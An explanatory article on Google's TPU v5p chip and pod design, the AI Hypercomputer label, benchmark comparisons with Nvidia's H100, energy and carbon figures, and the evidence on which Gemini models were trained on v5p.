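# Google's TPU v5p and AI Hypercomputer, and their use in training Gemini

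## What the chip, the pod and the AI Hypercomputer are

TPU v5p is a chip that Google designed for training large neural networks, the kind of software behind modern AI systems. TPU stands for Tensor Processing Unit, Google's name for its own chips that train and run these networks. Google revealed the first TPU in 2016. It uses TPUs for its own products and rents them to customers through Google Cloud. It announced v5p on December 6, 2023, the same day as Gemini, its family of large AI models. Google connects v5p chips in groups of 8,960, which it calls pods, and offers them as part of AI Hypercomputer, its name for a combination of AI hardware, software and rental terms.

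Training requires arithmetic, memory and communication. Most of the arithmetic is multiplication of matrices, large grids of numbers, some of which hold the model's parameters (the values that training adjusts). The parameters must be stored in memory close to the processor. A model of 175 billion parameters, the size of OpenAI's GPT-3, takes up 350 GB at two bytes per parameter. That is more than three v5p chips can hold, and training also needs memory for other values. Many chips must therefore share the work and exchange results at every step. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter in Google DeepMind's 2025 textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, estimates the time for arithmetic by dividing the number of operations by the chip's arithmetic rate, and the time for moving data by dividing the number of bytes by the rate at which memory or a network can move them. If the machine can calculate and move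 data at the same time, the job takes at least as long as the longer of the two.

Google aimed v5p at the largest such jobs. In the Google Cloud announcement, *Enabling next-generation AI workloads*, executives Vahdat and Lohmeyer called it the company's most powerful TPU and presented it alongside the cheaper v5e, which customers could already rent. The "p" stands for performance and the "e" for cost efficiency, according to Mah (2023) in *Google Launches TPU v5p AI Chip*. Google Cloud lists v5p at 459 trillion operations a second, with about 96 GB of memory and pods of 8,960 chips, compared with 197 trillion, 16 GB and 256 chips for v5e.

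Vahdat and Lohmeyer also wrote in the v5p announcement that Google had trained Gemini on TPUs. They didn't name a version, so readers could easily assume they meant v5p. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026), a review of five TPU generations by Google engineers, reports that Gemini 1.0 was trained on the older TPU v4 and Gemini 2.5 on v5p.

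### Inside the chip

A v5p chip has two main processors, which Google calls TensorCores. Each TensorCore contains four matrix multiply units. Each unit is a systolic array, a grid of 128 by 128 small circuits that each multiply two numbers and add the product to a running sum.

To multiply two matrices, the chip first loads a block of parameters into the grid, one number to a cell, where they stay. It then streams the input data in from the side, staggered along a diagonal. On each clock cycle, every cell multiplies its parameter by the input value passing through it, adds the sum from the cell above, and passes the new sum down. The results come out at the bottom. As Google Cloud's *TPU architecture* explains, no cell needs to fetch anything from memory during the multiplication, whereas a general-purpose processor has to read and store intermediate values for every calculation. The advantage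 grows with the size of the matrices, since multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes on the order of n³ operations on only n² numbers. However, a matrix with sides shorter than 128 leaves part of the grid idle.

TPU v5p has eight grids of 16,384 cells. Each cell does a multiplication and an addition per clock tick, making 262,144 operations in total, so the peak rate of 459 trillion a second implies a clock of about 1.75 GHz. TPU v4 has the same eight grids and a peak of 275 trillion, which implies about 1.05 GHz. The 1.67-fold gain in peak speed for ordinary training arithmetic therefore comes entirely from a faster clock. Vahdat and Lohmeyer advertised "more than 2X greater FLOPS" (floating-point operations per second) than v4, which the 16-bit figures do not support.

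The v5p's figure of 459 trillion operations a second is for BF16, a 16-bit format that Google devised for neural networks, with eight bits for the exponent and seven for the fraction. BF16 covers a very wide range of magnitudes at low precision, and the matrix units add up the products in a 32-bit format to limit the loss of precision. At launch Mah also reported 918 trillion operations a second in INT8, which stores whole numbers in eight bits. Google Cloud's *TPU v5p*, the current specification page, has no INT8 entry and lists 459 trillion for FP8, an 8-bit format with an exponent. Jouppi and colleagues write that Ironwood, Google's 2025 chip, added support for FP8 arithmetic, so v5p probably processes 8-bit integers at twice the BF16 rate but handles FP8 no faster than BF16. Only the BF16 figure is relevant to a model trained in that format.

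Besides its matrix units, each TensorCore has a vector unit and a scalar unit. The vector unit applies the same simple operation to 128 lanes of numbers at once, and handles the steps between matrix multiplications, such as turning raw scores into probabilities. The scalar unit reads the instructions and controls the other units. The chip also has four SparseCores, which Google built for recommendation systems. These systems look up rows scattered across enormous tables (with one row per word or product, for example), a task the matrix units handle poorly. Jouppi and colleagues report that SparseCores now also handle some of the communication between chips, which frees the TensorCores to calculate.

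The chip's main memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked beside the processor. The chip copies blocks of data from HBM into 128 MiB of much faster vector memory on the processor itself, and from there into the matrix units. Software schedules every copy in advance so that the next block arrives while the matrix units are still working on the current one.

Sources disagree on how much HBM the chip has. Jouppi and colleagues give 96 GiB in six stacks, Google Cloud gives 95 GiB, and TweakTown's *Google's new Cloud TPU v5p chip for AI training* gave 95 GB at launch. A GiB is about 7 percent larger than a GB, so 96 GiB is 103 GB, and the launch figure is about 8 percent lower. Most of that gap probably comes from writing GB for GiB. Six stacks of 16 GiB make 96 GiB, and the system may reserve the 1 GiB missing from Google Cloud's figure, though that is a guess.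 TweakTown also called the memory HBM3, but Google's engineers call it HBM2E, an earlier type, and they are more likely to be right.

The comparison below uses figures from Jouppi and colleagues, which match Google Cloud's *TPU v4* on v4's arithmetic and memory. The balance points come from dividing figures in the rows above them.

| | TPU v4 | TPU v5p |
|---|---|---|
| Peak BF16 rate per chip (trillion operations per second, or TFLOPS) | 275 | 459 |
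| Matrix units per chip | 8, each 128×128 | 8, each 128×128 |
| Vector memory per chip | 32 MiB | 128 MiB |
| HBM per chip | 32 GiB | 96 GiB |
| HBM bandwidth | 1,200 GB/s | 2,765 GB/s |
| Balance point (operations per byte) | 229 | 166 |
| Bandwidth per link between chips, one way | 50 GB/s | 100 GB/s |
| Chips per pod | 4,096 | 8,960 |
| Peak BF16 rate per pod (million trillion operations per second, or exaFLOPS) | 1.1 | 4.1 |

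The vector memory row slightly overstates v5p's advantage, because v4 had a further 128 MiB of on-chip memory that its two TensorCores shared. From v4 to v5p, memory capacity tripled and memory bandwidth rose by a factor of 2.3, while the arithmetic rate rose by a factor of 1.67.

In one second, v5p can do 459 trillion operations and read 2.765 trillion bytes from HBM. To keep the matrix units busy, a program must therefore do at least 459 ÷ 2.765, or about 166, operations with each byte it reads. This ratio is the chip's balance point. If a program falls below it, memory bandwidth limits its speed, so a program that does 83 operations per byte can reach at most half the peak rate.

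Whether a model can use the chip's peak arithmetic rate depends mostly on how many tokens (words or pieces of words) it processes at once. When a chip multiplies a large parameter matrix by a batch of B tokens in BF16, it does roughly B operations for every byte of parameters it reads. Processing one token at a time therefore gives about one operation per byte, or 0.6 percent of v5p's peak, and reaching the peak takes a batch of about 166 tokens. Training usually supplies thousands, so its large multiplications tend to be limited by arithmetic speed, while a chatbot that writes one token at a time for a few users is limited by memory bandwidth. The v4 chip needed 229 operations per byte to reach its peak, so v5p can reach its own with smaller batches.

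### From cubes to a pod

Google calls the direct links between TPUs the inter-chip interconnect (ICI). Each v5p chip has six of these links, one to each neighbor in a three-dimensional grid: left, right, front, back, above and below. Links at the edges of the grid wrap around to the opposite side, so every row of chips forms a ring. This arrangement is called a 3D torus.

The design dates from TPU v4, and *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) explains how Google arrived at it. The building block is a cube of 4×4×4 chips. These 64 chips and their 16 host computers fit comfortably in one rack, where short copper cables can connect the chips. The next size, 8×8×8, would have needed several racks. Each of the cube's six faces has 16 external links, 96 in all, which run over optical fiber to a set of optical circuit switches.

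A switch of this kind uses tiny movable mirrors to steer a beam of light from one fiber into another and hold it there. Unlike an ordinary network switch, it does not read the data or decide where each message should go. Resetting the mirrors takes milliseconds. For v4, Google used 48 switches, each with two ports for each of the 64 cubes. A v5p pod has 140 cubes, more than switches of that size could take, so its switching layer must be larger. On v4, the optical network made up less than 5 percent of the system's cost and less than 3 percent of its power.

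The switches let Google rearrange the pod without moving any cables, which is mainly useful for working around failures. A v5p pod has 2,240 host computers. If each worked 99.9 percent of the time and they failed independently, all of them would be up together only about 11 percent of the time. With the switches, an operator can leave out a cube that contains a broken host and use any other cube in the pod instead. The switches also help with scheduling. A job runs on a part of the pod that Google calls a slice. On TPU v3, the chips of a slice had to be next to each other, but on v4 and later the scheduler can pick idle cubes from anywhere in the pod. The ability to swap cubes also explains the pod's unusual size. Jouppi and colleagues write that Ironwood's chip count is not a power of two because Google wanted spare cubes. By the same reasoning, a v5p pod can run four jobs of 2,048 chips,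 which take 128 cubes, and have 12 cubes to spare.

How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About TPUs* gives the dimensions of the full pod as 16×20×28, which does come to 8,960. Those dimensions also account for a figure that Google prints without explanation. Bisection bandwidth measures how much data can pass between two halves of a network, cut at its narrowest point. Cut the v5p torus across its longest side and the cut face is 16×20, or 320 rings. Each ring crosses the cut twice, because it is a closed loop, which makes 640 links. At 100 GB/s each they carry 64,000 GB/s, exactly the number Jouppi and colleagues list. (The same paper heads its row for pod memory "PetaBytes" and enters 851 for v5p. It should read terabytes: 8,960 chips at 95 GB come to 851 TB. So Google's engineers used 95 for the pod and 96 for the chip.)

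The 4,480 chips in each half of the pod share the 64,000 GB/s between the halves. If all of them sent data to the far half at once, each would get about 14 GB/s, though its own six links can send 600. Distance also adds delay. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) shows for a smaller torus that a message never needs to travel further than half of each dimension, because it can go either way around a ring. For the v5p pod, that means up to 8 + 10 + 14 = 32 hops. The torus therefore works best when chips send data to their neighbors, and most training traffic can take that form. Chips that need to add up their results can pass partial sums around a ring, each adding its own share, so that each message goes only to a neighboring chip. Recommendation models strain the network more, because any chip may need a table row from any other.

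A small wiring change, called a twisted torus, eases that problem for some slices. The wraparound links in one direction connect to a chip shifted sideways by half the length of the longer side, instead of the chip directly opposite. This evens out a lopsided slice such as 4×4×8 and shortens the longest routes. In theory, it raises bisection bandwidth by about 70 percent for that shape and 40 percent for 4×8×8. Jouppi and colleagues measured most of that gain on v4, where throughput rose by 63 and 31 percent when every chip sent data to every other. Language models gain much less. Google Cloud reports an improvement of one or two percentage points in model FLOPs utilization, the share of a chip's peak rate that goes into the model's necessary computation, and advises customers to try both layouts. Twisting works only where each side of the slice equals the shortest side or is twice as long,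 so a full 16×20×28 pod cannot use it.

### Two networks of very different speed

Data that leaves a pod, or moves between separate slices of one pod, travels over the general data center network (DCN). The difference in speed between the DCN and ICI affects almost every decision about how to divide a model.

At launch, Vahdat and Lohmeyer gave the ICI bandwidth as 4,800 Gbit/s per chip, or 600 GB/s, while Google Cloud now lists 1,200 GB/s. Both figures describe the same six links, each of which carries 100 GB/s in each direction. The launch figure covers one direction and the current figure covers both. Google Cloud lists the DCN at 50 Gbit/s per chip, or 6.25 GB/s. Network engineers normally count one direction, so the fair comparison is 600 GB/s against 6.25 GB/s, a ratio of 96. Dividing the two figures on Google's specification page without adjusting for direction doubles that ratio,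 and overlooking that one is in bytes and the other in bits introduces a further error.

| Path | Bandwidth per chip | Time to move 1 GB | Operations the chip could do per byte moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 2,765 GB/s | 0.36 ms | 166 |
| ICI, six links, one way | 600 GB/s | 1.7 ms | 765 |
| DCN, one way | 6.25 GB/s | 160 ms | about 73,000 |

Developers can spread a model over many chips in several ways, which differ mainly in how often the chips must exchange data. In tensor parallelism, several chips each hold part of a single matrix and must combine their partial results before the next multiplication can start. This exchange happens in every layer, so it should run over ICI. In data parallelism, each group of chips has a full copy of the model and works on different examples, and the groups combine their gradients (the proposed changes to the parameters) only once per step.

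A rough calculation shows that the DCN is fast enough for the second kind. If two slices of 1,024 chips each hold one copy of the 175-billion-parameter model per slice, the gradients come to 350 GB in BF16, or 0.34 GB per chip. Exchanging them over the DCN takes about 55 milliseconds. If each slice processes 2 million tokens per step, the arithmetic takes at least 4.5 seconds, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. The exchange therefore adds little to the step, even if none of it overlaps with computation. Real runs have other overheads, but this leaves a wide margin for them.

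The shape of a slice matters for the same reason. Jouppi and colleagues describe v4 users who put data parallelism along one dimension of the torus and tensor parallelism along the other two. Others split the model by layers, so that each chip passes its output to the chip holding the next layer, and they might choose a long 4×4×32 slice for this instead of an 8×8×8 cube. Changing the slice's shape together with the model's settings made the example models 1.2 to 2.3 times faster.

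### What AI Hypercomputer covers

In the launch post, Vahdat and Lohmeyer defined the AI Hypercomputer as an architecture made up of hardware, open software, and ways of paying for both. It is not a single machine, although the name suggests one and they also wrote of a "TPU v5p AI Hypercomputer".

The hardware in the 2023 version comprised the chips, liquid cooling, storage and Jupiter, Google's data center network. The software includes XLA, a compiler that translates a developer's description of a model into instructions for the chip. Much of XLA's value comes from merging successive operations, so that intermediate results don't have to be written to HBM and read back. Much of v5p's speed depends on copies that software must schedule in advance, so a good compiler matters more here than on a processor that manages its own memory. Few developers use XLA directly. Most write in JAX, Google's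 Python library for numerical computing, or in PyTorch, the framework Meta created, and both pass their work to XLA.

Multislice lets one training job run across several slices, in the same pod or in different ones. Google Cloud's *Cloud TPU Multislice Overview* describes the method as standard data parallelism, in which chips within a slice communicate over ICI and data bound for another slice goes through the host computer's processor. OpenXLA's *Megascale XLA*, a compiler and runtime system, carries out these exchanges. Google Kubernetes Engine, Google's hosted version of a widely used open-source cluster manager, starts jobs on the right machines, saves their progress and restarts them after a failure.

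The name AI Hypercomputer has covered Nvidia's chips as well as Google's since at least April 2024. In *What's new with Google Cloud's AI Hypercomputer architecture*, Lohmeyer (2024) announced that v5p was generally available and that customers could rent Nvidia H100 processors under the same name. He quoted Runway, which makes video-generating models, describing its platform as "powered by AI Hypercomputer" and crediting thousands of H100s. A statement that someone trained a model on AI Hypercomputer is therefore no evidence that they used v5p or any other TPU.

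By 2026 the label had grown to cover nearly everything Google Cloud sells for AI work. Google Cloud's *AI Hypercomputer overview* calls it the "unified portfolio" for the company's AI infrastructure. In April, *What's next in Google AI infrastructure* (Vahdat and Lohmeyer, 2026) listed under it two eighth-generation TPUs, machines with Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors, Google's own Axion CPUs, conventional servers with Intel and AMD chips, several storage systems and a new data center network called Virgo. It also announced a trial of native PyTorch support, which would let developers run existing PyTorch models on TPUs without changing them. TPU 8t, the new training chip, keeps the 3D torus and extends it to 9,600 chips. Google dropped the torus for TPU 8i, which is for running finished models, because its engineers wanted fewer hops between distant chips.

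## Measured speed, energy efficiency and carbon emissions

A v5p chip's peak rate for 16-bit training arithmetic is 1.67 times that of a v4 chip. In their launch post, Vahdat and Lohmeyer claimed that v5p trained GPT-3 at 2.8 times v4's speed per chip, a much larger gain than in peak rate, and reported a 1.9-fold gain on an advertising model. Jeff Dean, chief scientist of Google DeepMind and Google Research, said in the same post that both groups had seen language models train twice as fast as on v4 in early use. All these figures come from Google's internal tests.

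Most of the gap between 1.67 and 2.8 seems to come from 8-bit arithmetic. *Google unveils TPU v5p pods to accelerate AI training* (2023), a launch-day news article, reported that v5p trained GPT-3 1.9 times as fast as v4 in BF16, and up to 2.8 times as fast only with 8-bit integers. Google's post also gives 1.9 for the advertising model, so the article may have mixed up the two tests, but Dean's figure of 2 for language models suggests that it didn't. The hardware could support a 2.8-fold gain, since v5p's peak speed with 8-bit integers is 3.3 times v4's 16-bit peak. A developer who stays with BF16 should therefore expect a gain closer to 1.9.

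Even a 1.9-fold speedup is about 14 percent more than the faster arithmetic accounts for. Memory could explain some of the difference, since v5p has three times v4's capacity and 2.3 times its bandwidth. Training uses the intermediate results of each pass through the model to work out how to adjust the parameters. If they don't all fit in memory, the chip has to discard some and recalculate them, so a larger memory saves work. Faster links between chips or better software could also have helped. Google's figures do not separate these causes.

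The advertising model predicts whether people will click on search ads. It depends heavily on looking up rows in large tables, so its 1.9-fold gain is a poor measure of arithmetic speed. That gain lies between the increases in peak arithmetic and memory bandwidth, which is plausible for such a model. Google timed complete training steps on 125 chips, according to its footnote, though this is probably an error for 128, or two cubes.

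### MLPerf results

Outsiders can check v5p's speed in MLPerf Training, a set of public tests that the industry consortium MLCommons organizes. Each company measures how long its system takes to train a standard model to a required quality. The relevant test trained GPT-3 for only about 1 percent of a full run, according to AIwire's *MLPerf Training 4.0* (2024). The times below are therefore in minutes, whereas full training would take days or months.

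In June 2024, Google submitted v5p results for 512, 1,024, 1,536 and 6,144 chips. The largest system was a single slice, connected entirely by ICI. In a statement that AIwire reprinted, Google described "near-linear scaling performance" with an efficiency of about 99.9 percent. Training time scaled less efficiently. According to an IEEE Spectrum article that DaoCloud (2024) reposted, 12 times as many chips finished about nine times as fast, which is an efficiency of about 75 percent.

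Google may have been measuring something else, such as tokens processed per second. With more chips, developers usually process more examples at each training step, and beyond a certain point the model needs more examples in total to reach the same quality. A system could therefore process tokens 12 times as fast but finish training only nine times as fast. This is only the most likely explanation, because Google did not define scaling efficiency in its statement.

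Nvidia's scaling claims need similar care. Dave Salvator, its director of accelerated computing products, told AIwire that the company had achieved "essentially linear scaling" from 3,584 H100 processors to 11,616, but the two results were a year apart and the software had improved in between. Nvidia reports that 512 H100s became 27 percent faster over that year. For the next round, XPU.pub's *Nvidia and Google Train to Win* found Nvidia's 11,616-chip system only 14 times as fast as a 512-chip one, with nearly 23 times the chips. That is a speedup of about 1.8 for each doubling of chips, roughly the same as v5p's.

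The November 2024 round, v4.1, also included Trillium, the TPU generation after v5p. Blocks and Files' *AI processing speeds continue to improve in MLPerf Training* reports 102 minutes for 512 Trillium chips. XPU.pub found Trillium only 8 percent faster than v5p when each system had 2,048 chips. If the same ratio holds at 512 chips, v5p needed about 110 minutes, and a ninefold speedup would bring that to about 12 minutes for 6,144 chips.

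| System | Chips | Minutes to complete the GPT-3 test |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 512 | about 51 |
| Trillium | 512 | 102 |
| TPU v5p | 512 | about 110 (estimate) |
| TPU v5p | 6,144 | about 12 (estimate) |
| Nvidia H100 | 11,616 | 3.4 |

By these figures, an H100 was about twice as fast as a v5p. The estimates are rough, but XPU.pub reached a similar ratio for the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. It also warned that the companies' systems are hard to compare.

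Both companies used 8-bit arithmetic here, Google with integers and Nvidia with FP8. Nvidia reported 904 trillion operations a second per chip in the 512-chip run. If v5p did the same work in 110 minutes, it averaged about 420 trillion per chip, or 91 percent of its BF16 peak. Large training runs don't get that close to the peak, so the 8-bit format must have raised v5p's speed substantially.

Trillium's small lead was surprising because Google had advertised it as 4.7 times as fast as v5e, which would make it about twice as fast as v5p. But these were early results, and software for new chips usually improves. AIwire's *New MLPerf Training v4.1 Benchmarks Highlight Industry’s Focus on New Systems* (2024) reports that MLCommons listed Trillium as a preview system. XPU.pub also noted that v5p's time at 6,144 chips had improved by 5.7 percent since June. That is barely more than the normal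 variation between runs, which MLCommons' *MLPerf Training Benchmark Suite Results* gives as very roughly 5 percent either way for most tests.

Newer v5p results on this test are unlikely. MLCommons (2025) replaced GPT-3 with Llama 3.1 405B, a larger and more recent model, in the June 2025 round. Google (2026) says its ten results in the November 2026 round came from Ironwood and Nvidia's Grace Blackwell.

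### Apple's comparison with the H100

MLPerf measures how soon a system finishes. Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) measures how fully it uses its hardware:

MFU = (tokens per second × necessary operations per token) ÷ (number of chips × peak operations per second per chip)

MFU counts only necessary calculations, so recalculating results that the chip has discarded keeps it busy without raising its MFU. MFU also compares each chip with its own peak speed, so it doesn't measure how fast the chip is.

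Google measured a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of 44 to 56 percent for GPT-style models on TPU v4, and cited 30 to 40 percent for similar models on other systems. In its MLPerf statement, Google reported that MFU was about 31 percent higher on 1,536 v5p chips than on 4,096 v5e chips. The network probably accounts for part of that difference, because the v5e run sent data between 16 pods over the slower data-center network, while the v5p run stayed within one slice.

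The most useful comparison of v5p and the H100 comes from Apple, which makes neither chip. *AXLearn* (Lee, Lan and colleagues, 2025) describes Apple's training software, which runs on both. Apple tested it against other software on Meta's Llama 2 models and on Qwen3 30B-A3B, which uses only about a tenth of its parameters for each token. Every run processed 1,024 text sequences per step.

| Model | Chips | Software | MFU | Tokens per second |
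|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 256 v5p | AXLearn | 66.2% | 1.7 million |
| Llama 2 7B | 256 H100 | AXLearn | 54.2% | 3.0 million |
| Llama 2 70B | 512 v5p | AXLearn | 68.0% | 360,000 |
| Llama 2 70B | 512 v5p | MaxText | 64.4% | 341,000 |
| Llama 2 70B | 512 H100 | AXLearn | 40.0% | 456,000 |
| Llama 2 70B | 512 H100 | Megatron-LM | 47.2% | 538,000 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 512 v5p | AXLearn | 31.6% | 1.3 million |
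| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 512 B200 | Megatron-LM | 20.2% | 4.1 million |

The number in a v5p slice's name is its count of TensorCores, and each chip has two. The larger slice listed by Lee and colleagues, "tpu-v5p-1024", therefore had 512 chips, with four in each of its 128 host computers. Mistaking 1,024 for the number of chips would halve the calculated speed per chip.

On the 70-billion-parameter model, v5p used a much larger share of its peak capacity than the H100, 68 percent against 40 percent, but processed fewer tokens because the H100's peak is far higher. The MFU and token figures for both chips running AXLearn imply an H100 peak of about 990 trillion operations a second, more than twice v5p's 459 trillion. The H100 therefore performed about 396 trillion useful operations a second to v5p's 312 trillion, making it 27 percent faster. With Megatron-LM, Nvidia's own training software, the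 H100 was 49 percent faster than v5p was with AXLearn.

Better software could not have closed that last gap in BF16, because 512 v5p chips would need an impossible MFU of about 102 percent to match 538,000 tokens a second. Eight-bit arithmetic might bring v5p closer, but the H100 can use it too, and the H100 was still ahead in the MLPerf test, where both chips used it.

Lee and colleagues do not say why the H100's MFU was so much lower. They attribute Megatron-LM's advantage over AXLearn to PyTorch, which can schedule work on the H100 more finely than XLA can, so software explains part of the gap. A chip with a higher peak speed also finishes its arithmetic sooner, which makes it more likely to have to wait for memory or other chips.

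Performance on v5p also depends on the software. Google's MaxText came within a few points of AXLearn, and Lee and colleagues think it lagged because of how it chooses which results to discard and recalculate. A PyTorch alternative did far worse, reaching 46.7 percent on the smaller Llama model and running out of memory on the larger one. Developers who prefer PyTorch could therefore have got much lower performance from v5p than the best figures, at least with the versions Apple tested.

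These results contradict some early press coverage. TechRadar's *Google is rapidly turning into a formidable opponent to BFF Nvidia* described v5p in its headline as "beating even the mighty H100". The article multiplied Google's 2.8-fold gain over v4 by an estimate that v4 was 1.2 to 1.7 times as fast as Nvidia's older A100. This made v5p 3.4 to 4.8 times as fast as an A100, compared with Nvidia's figure of four times for the H100. TechRadar called these "incredibly rough calculations" and asked for better benchmarks, but the headline didn't include that caveat. The same method with the BF16 gain of 1.9 instead of 2.8 makes v5p 2.3 to 3.2 times as fast as an A100, which is below Nvidia's figure for the H100.

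Lee and colleagues also studied how MFU changes as a system grows and the work per chip stays constant. For a 70-billion-parameter model, MFU fell from 63.0 percent on 256 chips to 52.4 percent on 4,096. For a 150-billion-parameter model, it fell from 40.6 percent on 8,192 chips to 37.6 percent on 32,768. They do not say which generation of TPU they used, so these figures are not evidence about v5p.

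### Power and carbon

The v5p was only slightly more energy-efficient than the v4. Jouppi and colleagues calculate that a v5p pod has about 3.5 times the peak output of a v4 pod and 3.35 times its rated power. They estimate that peak performance per watt improved by about 6 percent, though their rounded figures leave some uncertainty. The exact chip counts and peak rates give a 3.65-fold increase in output and an improvement of about 9 percent in peak performance per watt.

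Much of the extra power goes to the additional chips, but the pod's rated power per chip also rose by about half. The higher clock speed is a likely cause, because chips generally need a higher voltage to run faster, and their power use then rises more steeply than their speed.

Ironwood improved far more, to 5.6 times v5p's peak performance per watt. Jouppi and colleagues compare the chips in FP8, a number format that speeds up Ironwood but not v5p. In BF16, the ratio is about 2.8.

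Rated power, the heat that the system's cooling must be able to remove, is also only a stand-in for actual consumption. Jouppi and colleagues acknowledge that measurements of real workloads would be better, and their carbon figures use such measurements. They define compute carbon intensity as the greenhouse gas emissions for each operation that a chip performs in use. This includes operational emissions from generating the electricity and embodied emissions from making the hardware, with the embodied emissions spread over a six-year lifetime.

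By this measure, v5p is 1.1 times better than v4 overall. Its operational emissions per operation also improved by a factor of 1.1, and its embodied emissions per operation by a factor of 1.3. Making a v5p chip causes more emissions than making a v4 chip, but v5p does enough extra work over its lifetime to more than compensate.

Jouppi and colleagues use GPT-3 to illustrate the calculation. Training it took about 3.14 × 10²³ operations, and they put v5p's emissions at 265 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per 10¹⁸ operations. At that rate, training GPT-3 on v5p would emit about 83 million grams, or 83 metric tons. The paper's figure of "83 million metric tons" is too high by a factor of a million. The example is hypothetical, since OpenAI trained GPT-3 before v5p existed.

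The 83 tons also depend on how Google accounts for electricity, because the figure of 265 grams is reduced to reflect the carbon-free energy Google buys. Without that reduction, v5p's operational emissions alone are 712 grams per 10¹⁸ operations, compared with 793 for v4. In the GPT-3 example, electricity would then account for about 224 tons and manufacturing for roughly 20 more.

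## What Google and Apple report about training on v5p

Google and Apple have both published accounts of full training runs on v5p. Such runs can last long enough for many chips to fail, unlike benchmark tests.

### Which Gemini models used v5p

Google trained the first generation of Gemini on TPU v4 and v5e, depending on the model's size, according to its technical report, *Gemini* (2023). It trained Ultra, the largest version, on v4 pods in several data centers. ServeTheHome's launch article, *Google TPU v5p AI Chip Launches Alongside Gemini*, was therefore wrong to describe v5p as the chip Google "used to train its biggest public model yet", meaning Gemini. When Vahdat and Lohmeyer published the launch post, Google's own researchers were still in what Dean called "early-stage usage" of v5p.

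Google did not train the first Gemma models, smaller relatives of Gemini that anyone can download, on v5p either. According to *Gemma* (2024), it trained the 7-billion-parameter version on 4,096 v5e chips in 16 pods and the 2-billion-parameter version on 512 v5e chips in two pods. The 4,096 chips have a combined peak of about 0.8 exaFLOPS, a fifth of a v5p pod's. About 1,800 v5p chips, which would fit in a single slice, would match that peak.

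Google first names v5p in connection with Gemini 2.5, writing in *Gemini 2.5* (2025) that the "model family is the first to be trained on TPUv5p architecture". That rules out v5p for Gemini 1.5 but leaves Gemini 2.0 in doubt, because the paper also covers 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite, and Google uses "family" in it both for the whole set and for 2.5 alone.

Lohmeyer (2024) wrote in *Announcing the general availability of Trillium, our sixth-generation TPU* that Google had used Trillium to train Gemini 2.0. He didn't say that Google had used only Trillium, and different stages of training can run on different chips. Jouppi and colleagues mention v5p only in connection with Gemini 2.5. The simplest reading is that Google trained 2.0 on Trillium and 2.5 on v5p, though it may have used both chips for 2.0.

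Pod size may explain why the older chip trained the newer model. A Trillium pod has only 256 chips, so a very large job has to send far more of its data over the slower data center network. Jouppi and colleagues leave Trillium out of their review of training systems because it is meant mainly for running finished models.

The evidence for later models is less specific. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists the training hardware only as TPUs. Marin (2025), in *Google challenges Nvidia*, reported that Google had confirmed training the model entirely on its own chips. Ironwood is the most likely candidate. Twelve days before the date on that model card, Gupta and Krishnan (2025), in *From silicon to softmax*, called Ironwood the hardware behind both training and using "advanced models like Gemini". They didn't specify a version of Gemini, so v5p could still have been used. By October 2026,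 Google DeepMind's *Model cards* included Gemini 4 Argon. A month later, Vahdat (2026), in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, listed training Gemini among the uses of TPUs, but that remark covers eight generations of chips.

| Model | Training chips | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 | TPU v4 and v5e; v4 for Ultra | Google's technical report |
| Gemma 1 | v5e | Google's paper on the model |
| Gemini 1.5 | Not v5p | Google calls a later family the first on v5p |
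| Gemini 2.0 | Trillium, perhaps also v5p | Google Cloud's Trillium post; unclear wording in the 2.5 report |
| Gemini 2.5 | v5p | Google's technical report and its engineers' 2026 review |
| Gemini 3 Pro | TPUs, probably Ironwood | Model card; Google engineers' remark about Gemini in general |

### How Google trained Gemini 2.5

Google trained a Gemini model on several full v5p pods in more than one data center. It doesn't say how many pods it used, but even two would have 17,920 chips and a combined peak of 8.2 exaFLOPS. It also doesn't name the model, which was presumably Gemini 2.5 Pro, because Google trains the smaller versions partly on a larger model's predictions.

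The pods used data parallelism and combined their gradients synchronously, so no group of chips could start the next step until it had the combined result. One stalled group could therefore delay every pod.

Google reports hardware failures several times an hour, but a system with thousands of v5p chips can fail that often even if each chip is reliable. If 17,920 chips had three failures an hour in total, each chip, along with its share of the host computers and cables, would fail about once every eight months.

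Google coordinated the run with Pathways, its system in which a single Python program controls all the chips and tracks the state of the whole system. Large training jobs often run a copy of the program on every host computer instead, and the copies have to stay in step. Pathways can find chips that are slowing the others down and redistribute the work when some of them fail.

Google had already used Pathways for Gemini 1.0 and had kept a few cubes in each v4 pod on standby. After Gemini 1.5, it added the ability to continue training without a failed slice. Previously, the whole run waited ten minutes or more for healthy machines to take over. Now the system reorganizes around the remaining slices in tens of seconds and continues at about 97 percent of its normal throughput until the missing slice returns.

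With three failures an hour, waiting ten minutes after each one would waste 30 minutes, or half the run. If the system instead reorganizes in 30 seconds, three failures waste only a minute and a half. If each slice then takes ten minutes to recover, the system runs at 97 percent throughput for about 30 minutes, which loses the equivalent of another 54 seconds. The total loss is about 2.4 minutes an hour, or 4 percent.

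The 97 percent figure also gives a rough idea of how Google divided the machine. If throughput falls in proportion to the number of chips lost, one slice held about 3 percent of the run's chips. If each slice had been a whole pod, the run would have needed about 33 pods, or nearly 300,000 chips, so the slices were probably smaller than a pod.

### Catching silent errors

Some hardware faults don't stop the run. In silent data corruption (SDC), a faulty chip produces a wrong number without raising an error. That number can then enter the combined gradients and affect every copy of the model. On earlier large runs, it could take Google many hours to find the faulty machine. Google then had to go back to a point before the corruption and repeat every step after it.

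For Gemini 2.5, the system monitored training metrics and immediately repeated any step that looked suspicious. Google's method depends on deterministic software, which should give exactly the same result from the same inputs, so a difference between the two attempts suggests a hardware fault. To locate the fault, the system compared checksums, which are short numbers calculated from each chip's intermediate results. It usually identified a faulty chip within a few minutes of the first errors and removed it from the job.

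Google replayed about 0.25 percent of the steps, and 6 percent of those replays revealed real corruption from hardware errors. The rest were false alarms, which took little time compared with the hours of work that an unnoticed error could ruin.

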